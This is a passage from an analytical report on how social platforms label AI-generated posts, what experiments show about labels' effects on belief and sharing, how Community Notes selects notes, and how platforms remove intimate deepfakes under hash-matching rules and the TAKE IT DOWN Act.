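The interval applies only to the same mix of generators and devices. IPTC's analysis suggests that Instagram was reading ordinary photo metadata but not C2PA at the time. If so, an audit might have found a rate near zero with only OpenAI's images and well above 22% with only Meta's.

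The labeling rate for all AI posts on Instagram could be higher or lower than the 14% Indicator found. Indicator used generators from three big companies, while ordinary users also post files from tools that add no mark, or crop and re-save files before posting, which would lower the rate. But many ordinary creators declare their use of AI and auditors don't, which would raise it.

Labeling can depend heavily on creators declaring their AI content. AI Forensics examined AI content on TikTok and Instagram for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) and found that creators had applied all but one of the TikTok labels it saw. An upload audit would have missed the creators' labels, because it counts only those the platform applies without the uploader's help.

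### The audit of September 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a newer upload test on 21 September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files, since some tools made only one of the two. They posted the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts, checked for labels after 24 hours and then deleted the posts. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

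| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8, videos only) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram probably got much better at labelling between the March and September audits. The two audits used different generators, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But in September Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose images it had mostly missed in March. Five files is a tiny sample, but Instagram would be very unlikely to label all five if it were still missing six in every seven.

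Every platform labelled the files from its own company's generator. Instagram labelled Meta's image, X labelled Grok's files, YouTube labelled Gemini's video, and TikTok labelled the files from CapCut, an editing app owned by its parent company. The platforms did worse with competitors' tools. X did not label the files from Meta and CapCut, and YouTube did not label Grok's video.

It is unclear why TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, since both carried the Content Credentials that TikTok says it reads. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. YouTube's new classifier may have detected it.

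All four platforms labelled the test video from Gemini, but only TikTok labelled the one from Kling, another video generator. Whether platforms labelled the flood video would therefore depend heavily on the tool its maker used.

When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original metadata was gone, as in The Washington Post's test a year earlier. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect remained. TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, including as Content Credentials, so another platform could detect it. YouTube did so for some posts.

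Rijsbosch and colleagues also checked the posts they had found by searching, which are a better guide to what users see. Of the 43 deepfakes they found with terms such as "war" and "trump", 14 (33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 47%) carried one of the platforms' AI labels. No platform labelled more than half of the AI-generated posts found with these terms, although Instagram may label four in five test uploads.

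Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found using search terms such as "madewithai". People who write that in a caption are open about using AI, so they are more likely to declare it and less likely to remove a mark. Somebody who invents war footage has reason to hide the use of AI. The platforms' current methods therefore work best on the posts least likely to deceive anyone.

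These figures also count labels that viewers would have to look for. Across the researchers' full collection of 10,722 posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description.

### Labels on short videos

Upload audits count missing labels but not unnecessary ones. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, looked for both. Kuipers collected 12,315 TikTok videos and YouTube Shorts with AI-related hashtags. She then took 154 labelled and 154 unlabelled videos from each platform and judged whether that platform's rules required a label.

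| | TikTok | YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled videos that needed a label | 151 of 154 | 49 of 154 |
| Unlabelled videos that needed a label | 74 of 154 | 29 of 154 |

TikTok seems to label too little and YouTube too much, but most of these errors are fairly harmless. Nearly all of YouTube's unnecessary labels were on clearly unrealistic AI content, which YouTube exempts, such as the satire with the pigeon. These labels were accurate, and the videos wouldn't have fooled viewers anyway. Clearly unrealistic videos also made up 85% of TikTok's misses. They counted as misses because Kuipers read TikTok's rules as covering them. The remaining misses were more worrying and included celebrities' likenesses and altered footage of real events.

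In the checked sample, 67% of the TikTok videos that needed a label had one, compared with 63% on YouTube. These aren't the platforms' real rates, because Kuipers deliberately made half of the sample labelled videos. In the full collection, 37% of the TikTok videos and 52% of the Shorts had labels. Weighting the results accordingly gives:

- **TikTok:** about 36% of all the videos had a label they needed and 30% lacked one, so TikTok's rate was 36 / (36 + 30), or about 54%.
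- **YouTube:** about 17% had a label they needed and 9% lacked one, so YouTube's rate was about 65%.

YouTube therefore does better once the sample's design is taken into account. Both figures probably overstate how much the platforms label, since creators who use AI hashtags are unusually open about AI. YouTube's labels were also easy to miss in 2025, when fewer than 1% of its labelled videos showed the label in the player.

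### AI companies' own detectors

To find an invisible watermark, a platform needs a working detector, and the company that designed the watermark should have the best one. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or audio. New rules in California and the EU had just begun to require such companies to make their output detectable. Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. In 243 tests of the other companies' detectors, only one correctly identified every image from its own company's generator.

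Ordinary edits explain some of these failures. EBU (2026), the European broadcasters' association, describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Google's detector failed when EBU gave it a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

Companies may have better detectors that they don't release. But if Meta's public tool is representative, Instagram can't rely on a watermark to recognise a cropped picture, even one from Meta's own generator.

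### Three billion labels out of how many?

TikTok publishes a running total of its AI labels but not how many AI posts people upload. TikTok (2025) reported over 1.3 billion labeled videos in November 2025, and C2PA reported that the total had passed 3 billion by late July 2026.

The missing number makes an enormous difference. TikTok added about 1.7 billion labels in those eight months. At roughly 140 billion uploads a year, people posted about 96 billion videos over the same period, so TikTok labelled around 1.8% of them. Suppose that all the labels were correct and went to new videos:

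| If AI made this share of uploads | TikTok labelled this share of AI videos |
|---|---|
| 2% | 89% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 18% |

The 1.7 billion labels could therefore reflect excellent or poor coverage. The total could rise while coverage got worse, if the number of AI videos grew faster than the number of labels. It also combines creators' own declarations with TikTok's detections, so it doesn't measure how well TikTok detects AI videos that creators don't declare.

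Official data don't show how often platforms label AI content. Platforms have to send their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to pick out decisions to add an AI label. Instagram tags some entries as synthetic media, but almost all of those record a removal or a demotion. TikTok could supply a useful figure by having reviewers check a random sample of videos, weighted by views, and publishing the share of AI videos that carried a label.

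Adverts are one area where an outside company has published both how much AI content it found and how much was disclosed. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection and so has an interest in the result, examined Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The flagged files were one in 11 of the total, which implies that the company checked about 37,000. Even if its detector wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine files, that would explain only about 700 of the flags. Some of the other flagged files may have contained AI edits too small to need a disclosure, but two is still a very low number.

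### How to audit Meta's new penalties

As of early December 2026, nobody had published an audit of Meta's rule of 2 December, which limits the reach of realistic AI posts without a label. An audit that repeated the earlier upload tests by Indicator and by Rijsbosch and colleagues wouldn't show how often a platform labels real photographs as AI, because those tests used only AI-made files.

Adam Mosseri blamed metadata from editing software for the false labels in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*. A good audit would therefore include photos straight from a camera, photos edited without AI, and photos with small AI edits, which the new rule exempts.

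An audit would also need many real photographs. If Meta wrongly flagged 1% of them, an auditor who uploaded 100 would still have a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes. As a rule of thumb, if *n* uploads produce no false flags, auditors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that Meta flags fewer than one real photograph in a thousand, they would have to upload about 3,000 without a false flag.

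The search results from August give a rough idea of the error rate. Of the 323 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined and didn't identify as generated or manipulated, five had an AI label. If all five labels were wrong, and none of the posts was a convincing fake, the error rate would be about 1.5%. That is only a few posts in this sample, but the same rate would affect a huge number of people on Instagram. Few of the 323 posts were edited photographs, however, so the estimate is of little use for judging the risk to people who post such photographs, who have the most reason to worry.

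Harrison Dupré reports that Meta tells creators when it has limited a post, so the penalty should be easier to observe than most reach limits. Auditors could count these notices on their own accounts. They would still have to compare views to confirm that posts with a notice are recommended less and that posts without one were not penalized.

Auditors could then test two ways to restore recommendations for wrongly flagged photographs. They would ask Meta to review half of the photographs and falsely declare that the other half were made with AI. If the false declaration restored recommendations at once while reviews took days, honest photographers would have an incentive to lie. To test the penalty for repeat offenders, auditors would need some accounts that post different numbers of unlabelled AI images and others that post only real images.

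Auditors could avoid showing fake floods to strangers by posting harmless pictures, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. But Meta may check images of floods more closely than images of pedestrians, so such an audit could underestimate how well it enforces the rule where it matters most.

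## Whether labels change what people believe and share

A label on the flood video helps only if viewers notice it, understand that AI made the footage, conclude that the town didn't flood, and decide not to share the video. Researchers often measure one of these four steps and draw conclusions about the rest, but a label can affect one step without affecting another. In experiments, an AI label usually makes people believe a false post slightly less, but often doesn't change their willingness to share it.

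### Labels in people's own Facebook feeds

*Human or AI* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), from the Canadian think tank the Dais, is the most realistic test of whether people notice labels. It surveyed 2,472 Canadian residents aged 16 and over between September and November 2024. A browser extension collected the first 50 posts from each participant's Facebook feed, and the researchers rebuilt the feed with two AI-generated posts added, one about Canada's House of Commons. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI-generated posts with no label, with a small disclaimer at the top, or behind a full-screen notice that hid each post until the participant removed it. Participants scrolled as they normally would, then answered questions.

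| | No label | Small label | Full-screen notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the House of Commons post | 46% | No significant change | 39% |
| Remembered the other post | 67% | No significant change | 43% |
| Called the labelling effective | 39% | 39% | 60% |

The small label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the posts were or whether they would share them. The full-screen notice, which the Dais calls the most effective label, mainly reduced how many people saw the posts. People shown the notice who remembered a post were just as likely to believe it, and to say they would share it, as people who saw no label.

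The notice can still reduce total sharing, because some users choose not to remove it and so never see the post. If 36% fewer people see a post and the rest share it at the usual rate, total sharing also falls by 36%. For the House of Commons post, the equivalent figure is 15%. The comparison among people who remembered a post also doesn't isolate the notice's effect, because those who chose to remove the notice may have been more curious or more trusting than those who didn't.

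The question about effectiveness is harder to interpret, because 39% of the people who saw no label said that the labelling was effective. Full-screen notices would also be tiresome on every harmless AI-generated post, so a platform would probably have to save them for posts that could do serious harm.

Lockhart and Tessono also asked people how often they came across deepfakes. Nearly half (47%) said at least weekly, about double the figure in an earlier Dais survey, and one in five said several times a day. Among TikTok users, 78% said they saw them at least a few times a month. But people can only report the deepfakes they recognise, and some of what they report may be real. Only 45% of all respondents could correctly say what a deepfake is. The survey is therefore better evidence of how often people think they see deepfakes than of how often they actually do.

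### Belief falls more than sharing

In larger experiments that showed people a post directly, small labels affected belief. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label reduced people's stated willingness to share the post by only 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

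Labels that read "Manipulated" and "False" reduced belief by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, and made people less willing to share. In the second experiment, a label that described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. So platforms that use a plain AI label are using one of the weaker options, at least for false posts.

Sharing changes less than belief, probably because accuracy is only part of why people share a post. They also share posts that are funny or that annoy people they disagree with. Some respondents said they missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. More people would presumably miss it in a feed, which may be why the Dais found no effect.

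Adding detail to a label doesn't seem to change what people believe or share. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed each of 105 university students three versions of a label for AI-generated images. The basic version said that an image was AI-generated. The second also described the image and named the AI model, and the third added a warning that the image might not represent real events. Students found the longest label clearest and most informative, but the amount of detail had no significant effect on whether they believed an image or would like or share it. Every AI image in the study had a label, so the results don't show whether a label is better than none.

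### People who know a video is fake still rely on it

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a warning stronger than a small label. They made a deepfake in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. Before watching it, some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

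In one experiment, 87% of the people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The warning reduced this to 47%, still far above the 10% among people who saw a version in which background noise covered the confession. In each of three experiments, about half of the participants who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it (54%, 45% and 50%).

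These experiments were small, with 175 to 275 people in each. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that, because Carter doesn't exist, participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which he was guilty. Someone who sees a flagged deepfake of a real politician can look for other evidence. Still, the results suggest that a politician in a labelled deepfake has reason to want it removed.

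Written arguments are different, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages about public policies, including drug imports and pay for college athletes, on 1,601 Americans. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, 92% of participants believed the label, but the messages persuaded people just as well as they did without it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from 3,861 British adults. The label made a text about a policy seem less accurate and less interesting, but didn't change support for the policy.

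That doesn't necessarily mean labelling failed. A good argument for importing cheaper drugs is still good if AI wrote it, but footage of a flood is evidence only if a camera recorded it.

### "Made with AI" doesn't mean "false"

An AI label indicates that a post was made with AI, while a "false" label indicates that its claim is untrue. Both would be accurate on the flood video. If the town had flooded and a local newspaper had illustrated the story with an AI picture, only the AI label would be accurate. The pigeon satire also needs at most an AI label. A "false" label would be literally correct but unnecessary, because nobody thinks the debate took place.

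Viewers don't keep the two messages apart. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 simulated posts. Half the claims were true and half false, and within each half AI had made half the images. A control group saw no labels. The others saw "AI-Generated" labels, which were all correct for one group and sometimes wrong for another. Applied to posts about floods, the results look like this:

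| Post | Correct AI label? | Belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI video of a flood that never happened | Yes | Fell |
| AI picture illustrating a real flood | Yes | Fell |
| Real photograph of an old flood, with the wrong town | No | Rose |
| Real photograph of a real flood, correctly described | No | No clear change |

Labels helped slightly with the first kind of post. People correctly rejected 85% of false claims when the AI image was labelled, compared with 82% when it wasn't. But labels made people worse at judging the second and third kinds. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true, instead of looking at the claim more carefully.

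To measure the overall effect, they used a statistic called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who can't tell true from false scores zero. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At those levels, someone with no general tendency to answer "true" or "false" would be right about 59% of the time without labels and about 58% with them. The drop was only just statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

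A much larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, supports the second row of the table. In its two experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI images reduced people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which an AI label made scientific misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. That result is hard to reconcile with most of the other experiments, which found that labels make false posts less believable.

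TikTok has begun to educate users about AI labels, according to Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* (2026). This could help if users learn that an AI label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true.

### What happens to posts without a label

Platforms fail to label many AI posts, so viewers might take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two of the study's three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images.

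On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label reduced people's confidence that the event shown had happened by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also increased confidence in the unlabelled images by 0.019, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Most of that increase may be harmless, because it was 0.024 for real photographs, while the 0.011 increase for unlabelled AI images could be due to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle whether the two increases differ. The 11,044-person study also found that labelling only some content makes the unlabelled content seem more authentic.

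The figures from Germany allow a rough estimate of how much labelling is enough. If a platform labels a share *L* of AI fakes, average belief in those fakes changes by:

−0.091*L* + 0.019(1 − *L*)

Labels reduce belief overall when *L*, the share of content labelled, is above about 17%. In the September 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled about a third of the deepfakes found by searching for terms such as "war", so on this measure even patchy labelling is worthwhile.

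The estimate looks worse if it includes real photographs with false captions, which were almost four times as common as AI images among the misleading images that X users had flagged. Suppose a platform hosts 100 AI fakes and 375 miscaptioned photographs, and labels 33 of the fakes. Labels would reduce belief by a total of 3.0 points across the 33 labelled fakes, but increase it by 1.3 points across the 67 unlabelled fakes and by 7.1 points across the photographs.

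This doesn't prove that labels do more harm than good. The real photographs in the German study showed real events, so the increase may be smaller for miscaptioned ones. Participants also saw three labels in 12 posts, far more than most people see in their feeds. But the side effect applies to every unlabelled post, so even a very small one could outweigh the benefit.

### Creators lose likes

Labels seem to have a clearer effect on how people respond to ordinary creators. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) found that disclosure reduced engagement, both in TikTok posts made after the platform introduced its disclosure policy and in a set of eight experiments. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* puts the TikTok sample at 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and The Daily Carnage's *Made With AI* (2026) reports that likes fell by 7–8%.

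Carney and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker sense of connection with the creator, partly because viewers think the creator made less effort. Disclosures that signal more effort can reduce the drop. In two experiments with 325 and 371 participants, reported in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer also found that people engaged less with Instagram content labeled as AI-generated. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, the content was identical with and without the label, and the effect was strongest for emotional posts and smaller for content that AI had only enhanced.

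These results seem to conflict with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that labels had almost no effect on intentions to like or share. The likely reason is that they tested misleading images presented as news, where a personal bond with the creator hardly matters. If so, AI labels mainly affect the wrong content, somewhat reducing likes for honest creators while doing little to stop people from sharing something like a fake image of a flood.

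### How Community Notes chooses a note

Users can write notes that give information an AI label can't, such as "This flood didn't happen, and the video is AI-generated." X's Community Notes let users do this, and Meta now uses a similar system in the United States.

X doesn't simply publish the notes with the most votes. Its published algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as:

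predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

In this formula, *μ* is the average rating and *i*ᵤ measures how generous a rater is. The *f* terms place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings without asking anyone about their politics. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for viewpoint. X's code has generally required an *i*ₙ of about 0.40 before a note appears.

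Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1, and that *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. If everyone rates a note helpful (1), the model can fit this with *i*ₙ = 0.8 and *f*ₙ = 0, and X shows the note. If the 90 rate it helpful and the ten don't (0), the best fit is *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, and X doesn't show the note even though 90% of raters rated it helpful. The real algorithm adds adjustments that this example leaves out.

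A note on the flood video should pass fairly easily if nobody has a political reason to defend the video. If the caption blames the environment minister, the minister's opponents may rate the note unhelpful, and it may never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90% of the notes submitted on X were never shown.

Notes are also slow. Chrysidis and colleagues found that a misleading AI video on X typically gets its first note after about half a day. Raters then still have to agree on the note. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cuts reposts by almost half once it appears, but by only 11–12% over the post's whole life. These figures imply that about three quarters of reposts happen before the note appears. The estimates cover misleading posts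 in general. The overall reduction could be smaller for AI videos, which tend to get notes later.

In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs write notes. This could shorten the wait for a first draft and cover more posts. But human raters still decide which notes appear, so each note still has to wait for raters to agree.

### What platforms would have to release

Most of the evidence on AI labels comes from surveys with invented posts or feeds. The Dais used people's real feeds, but rebuilt them outside Facebook and asked people whether they would share posts. Only the TikTok analysis and the research on Community Notes observed behaviour on live platforms, and neither measured belief. Because creators often decide for themselves whether to disclose AI use, the TikTok data alone can't prove that disclosure caused the drop in likes.

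As *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains, outside researchers can post, reply, send messages or buy adverts on a live platform, but they don't control the underlying system. So they can't test a label by showing the same video with it to one random group of users and without it to another.

A platform can measure even a small effect of labels on sharing. Suppose 1% of viewers share a video and a label reduces this to 0.95%. A researcher would need about 600,000 viewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No survey is that large, but Instagram displays AI labels far more often than that every day. If withholding labels from some users seemed wrong or broke the law, the platform could compare a small label with a prominent one.

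Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on companies that distribute AI media to share more data about how labels affect audiences. To settle the main questions, the companies would need to publish views, shares and likes for each randomly assigned group of users, with separate figures for true posts, false posts and satire. They would also need to ask a sample of users in each group what they noticed and whether they believed the claim. The same figures would be needed for the unlabelled posts those users saw, including real photographs with false captions, because labels could do harm there without anyone noticing.

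## Whether platforms remove intimate deepfakes and scam adverts in time

Almost everyone wants intimate deepfakes and scam adverts removed, and most large platforms already ban both. But these bans help only if platforms find and remove the posts quickly, and there is little public evidence on how quickly they do.

### How hash matching catches a copy

Hash matching is the main automatic defence against an intimate image that somebody has already reported. It works like this:

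1. Software shrinks the picture to a small grid and turns its pattern of light and dark into a string of ones and zeros, called a hash or fingerprint. PDQ, a method that Meta has made public, produces 256 digits.
2. Somebody adds the fingerprint to a database that several platforms share. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets adults create the fingerprint on their own phone or computer, so they don't have to send the picture to anyone.
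3. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its fingerprint and counts how many digits differ from each fingerprint in the database.
4. If the count is at or below a threshold, say 31 of the 256 digits, the platform treats the upload as a copy and blocks it or sends it to a moderator.

Two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half the digits, or 128, so a threshold of 31 leaves a wide margin. The threshold can't be zero because resizing or compressing a picture usually changes a few digits.

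Bigger edits, such as a heavy crop or a mirror image, can push a copy over the threshold. A platform can raise the threshold to catch more of them, but it will also match more unrelated pictures, and a large database makes this worse. If one comparison in a trillion gives a false match, a platform with a million fingerprints in its database will wrongly flag one upload in a million, or 1,000 a day if it receives a billion uploads daily.

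Changing the matching threshold does not solve the problem of new images. If the user runs the same holiday photograph through the app again, the app may generate a different body or pose, and the new picture's fingerprint will be unrelated to the old one. If he does this ten times, the woman would have to add all ten pictures to the database. She needs copies to do that, and she is less likely to have them than copies of a private photograph she took herself. She may not even know the deepfakes exist.

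### Fifty AI-made nudes on X

In the best public test of whether reporting an image gets it removed, Li, Zhang and colleagues generated nude pictures of five women who didn't exist (*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024). They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the women didn't resemble anyone real. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts and waited at least ten days to see whether X would act by itself. Then they posed as the women and reported the posts.

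They reported half the posts under X's rule against non-consensual nudity and the other half as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under this US law, a platform that ignores valid notices can become liable for its users' infringements.

| | Copyright report | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
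| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No penalty or notice |

X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so each route may have had only five independent tests instead of 25. Even so, five successes on one route and five failures on the other would be unlikely by chance. X's nudity form also asked for an official ID, and an invented woman may be less convincing than a real one. The posts averaged only eight views, which could have made them a low priority, but X acted promptly on equally obscure posts when the report mentioned copyright.

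In an earlier trial, reporting one picture to X didn't remove an identical copy, even from the same account. Hash matching should easily catch such copies, so X either wasn't using it for these reports or wasn't using it well.

Copyright is a poor remedy for victims of intimate deepfakes. The rights usually belong to whoever took the original photograph, so a victim may have no claim if a friend took it. X also passes the complainant's name, email and street address to the person who posted the image, which is a serious reason for a victim not to complain if her abuser doesn't know where she lives.

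Qiwei Li, the lead author, says in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026) that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports this for X, but the same law is much less effective elsewhere. In *A Law of One's Own* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues found that, of the web addresses in copyright complaints about intimate images, hosts removed only 4% within 48 hours. The most frequently reported sites were small. A legal duty seems to work best on a large company that already has staff and software for handling notices.

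### The 48-hour rule

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime in most circumstances to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of an identifiable person without consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to run a process for removing such images.

The person in the image, or someone she authorises, must send a signed request that gives her contact details, identifies the image and states in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and make "reasonable efforts" to remove any "known identical copies". X would have met this deadline for the copyright reports but missed it by at least 19 days for the nudity reports.

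The law's wording on copies covers only identical ones. A cropped or mirrored version is arguably not identical, and a second deepfake made from the same photograph certainly isn't, so the law requires less than good hash matching can deliver. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the platforms' duties, advises companies to use hashing to stop removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

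The definition of an intimate image leaves another gap. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, notes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that pictures of someone in a bikini or lingerie don't technically qualify, which would exclude many of the images Grok made. Platforms can still remove these images under their own rules.

Forty-eight hours may also be too long. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. The 48 hours start only when the platform receives a valid request, so a deepfake of a classmate could reach most of its eventual audience before the deadline. Removal would still help by keeping the image out of later searches for the victim's name. Pfefferkorn's research suggests that victims fear those searches, partly because employers and new partners may make them.

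### What is known about compliance

On the day the duty began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline or have no removal process. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the law. A platform can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If 25 real women had sent X the requests it ignored in 2024, and each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.3 million.

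The day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. The letters weren't a formal finding that the companies had broken the law. In them, the FTC also didn't object to the tools themselves, so a company could comply with this part of the Act by adding a removal form and still offer its tool.

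The only broad check on platforms since then looked at their reporting forms. Indicator reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline, and found some way to report an intimate deepfake on all but Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting options were hard to find. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and required an account, which a victim may not have. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months.

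A platform can have a reporting form and still not act on reports. X had one in 2024, when it ignored all 25 nudity reports in an audit. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of that audit since the law took effect, although it would be fairly cheap. The researchers could use the same fictional women and check whether X now removes the pictures within 48 hours and also finds the copies.

The companies could publish much better evidence. Pfefferkorn wants them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removals take and how often they restore a picture they removed. The Act requires none of this. She thought the end of 2026 would be a reasonable time for the first figures.

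Public enforcement has so far been clearest against people and sites that specialise in this material. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The FTC says it is investigating violations, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). As of early December, it does not seem to have fined a major platform. In Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates predicted that only court cases would make companies implement the law properly.

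Even perfect compliance would leave victims with a lot of work. Li points out that they still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when one appears on another site. They also can't report images they haven't found, and Indicator notes that many deepfakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages.

### Can people abuse the removal process?

Critics worry that people will use the Act to remove lawful images. A platform isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, and it doesn't have to offer the uploader an appeal. The Act sets no penalty for a false request. Under copyright law, by contrast, uploaders can contest a notice, and anyone who knowingly files a false one is liable for damages.

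Suppose a platform loses 10 cents by removing a lawful picture, and one in 1,000 wrongly rejected requests leads to the maximum penalty. The expected cost of a wrong rejection is then about $53, and the earlier formula for when a platform removes a post, *k* / (*k* + *f*), gives a threshold of about 0.2%. A platform that cared only about money would therefore remove a picture even if it were 99.7% sure that the request was false.

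Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries most about sex workers who publish their own pictures, trans people and political speech. President Trump has said he would use the law himself, claiming that nobody is treated worse online than he is. Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to be gentler with companies close to the administration, particularly X.

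Supporters can partly answer this criticism because the duty applies only to valid requests about intimate images. A platform can reject a politician's complaint about an unflattering cartoon without breaking the law. ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the Act as requiring platforms to assess the substance of a request, at least to some extent, before removing content. But it warns that disputes about consent can be complicated and that the Act gives little guidance on what evidence to consider. Supporters writing for Tech Policy Press accept that takedown systems attract abusive requests. They want companies to go beyond the legal minimum by designing processes that preserve consensual content and publishing how they respond to complaints.

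I think the critics are right to object to the lack of an appeal, and Congress could add one without slowing removals. A platform could hide a reported picture at once, let the uploader reply, and restore it if the report was false. A sex worker whose picture was falsely reported would still lose some income while she waited, but that harm is easier to undo than a deepfake spreading through a school. Without figures on how many reports platforms reject and how many removals they reverse, nobody outside the companies can tell how common false reports are.

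### Britain's check at upload

In Britain, Ofcom's hash-matching rule requires the services it covers to compare uploads with fingerprints of known intimate images, including deepfakes, so that they can act before a victim complains to each of them. Ofcom (2026) warned on 9 September that companies had "only weeks left" to put measures in place, so the deadline fell in the autumn of 2026.

This requirement should help most when an abuser posts the same picture repeatedly or moves it between platforms, because one entry in a shared database can block the picture on every service that uses it, whereas the American process requires a separate request to each platform. But somebody still has to find the first copy before the database can block it. The requirement is too recent for anyone to have measured how well companies comply.

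### Why adverts should be easier to stop

Scam investment adverts are a different problem because the platform sells the space they appear in. Platforms normally review adverts before showing them, whereas most ordinary posts go live within moments. Waiting a few hours for review is usually acceptable for an honest advertiser, but not for someone posting footage of a protest.

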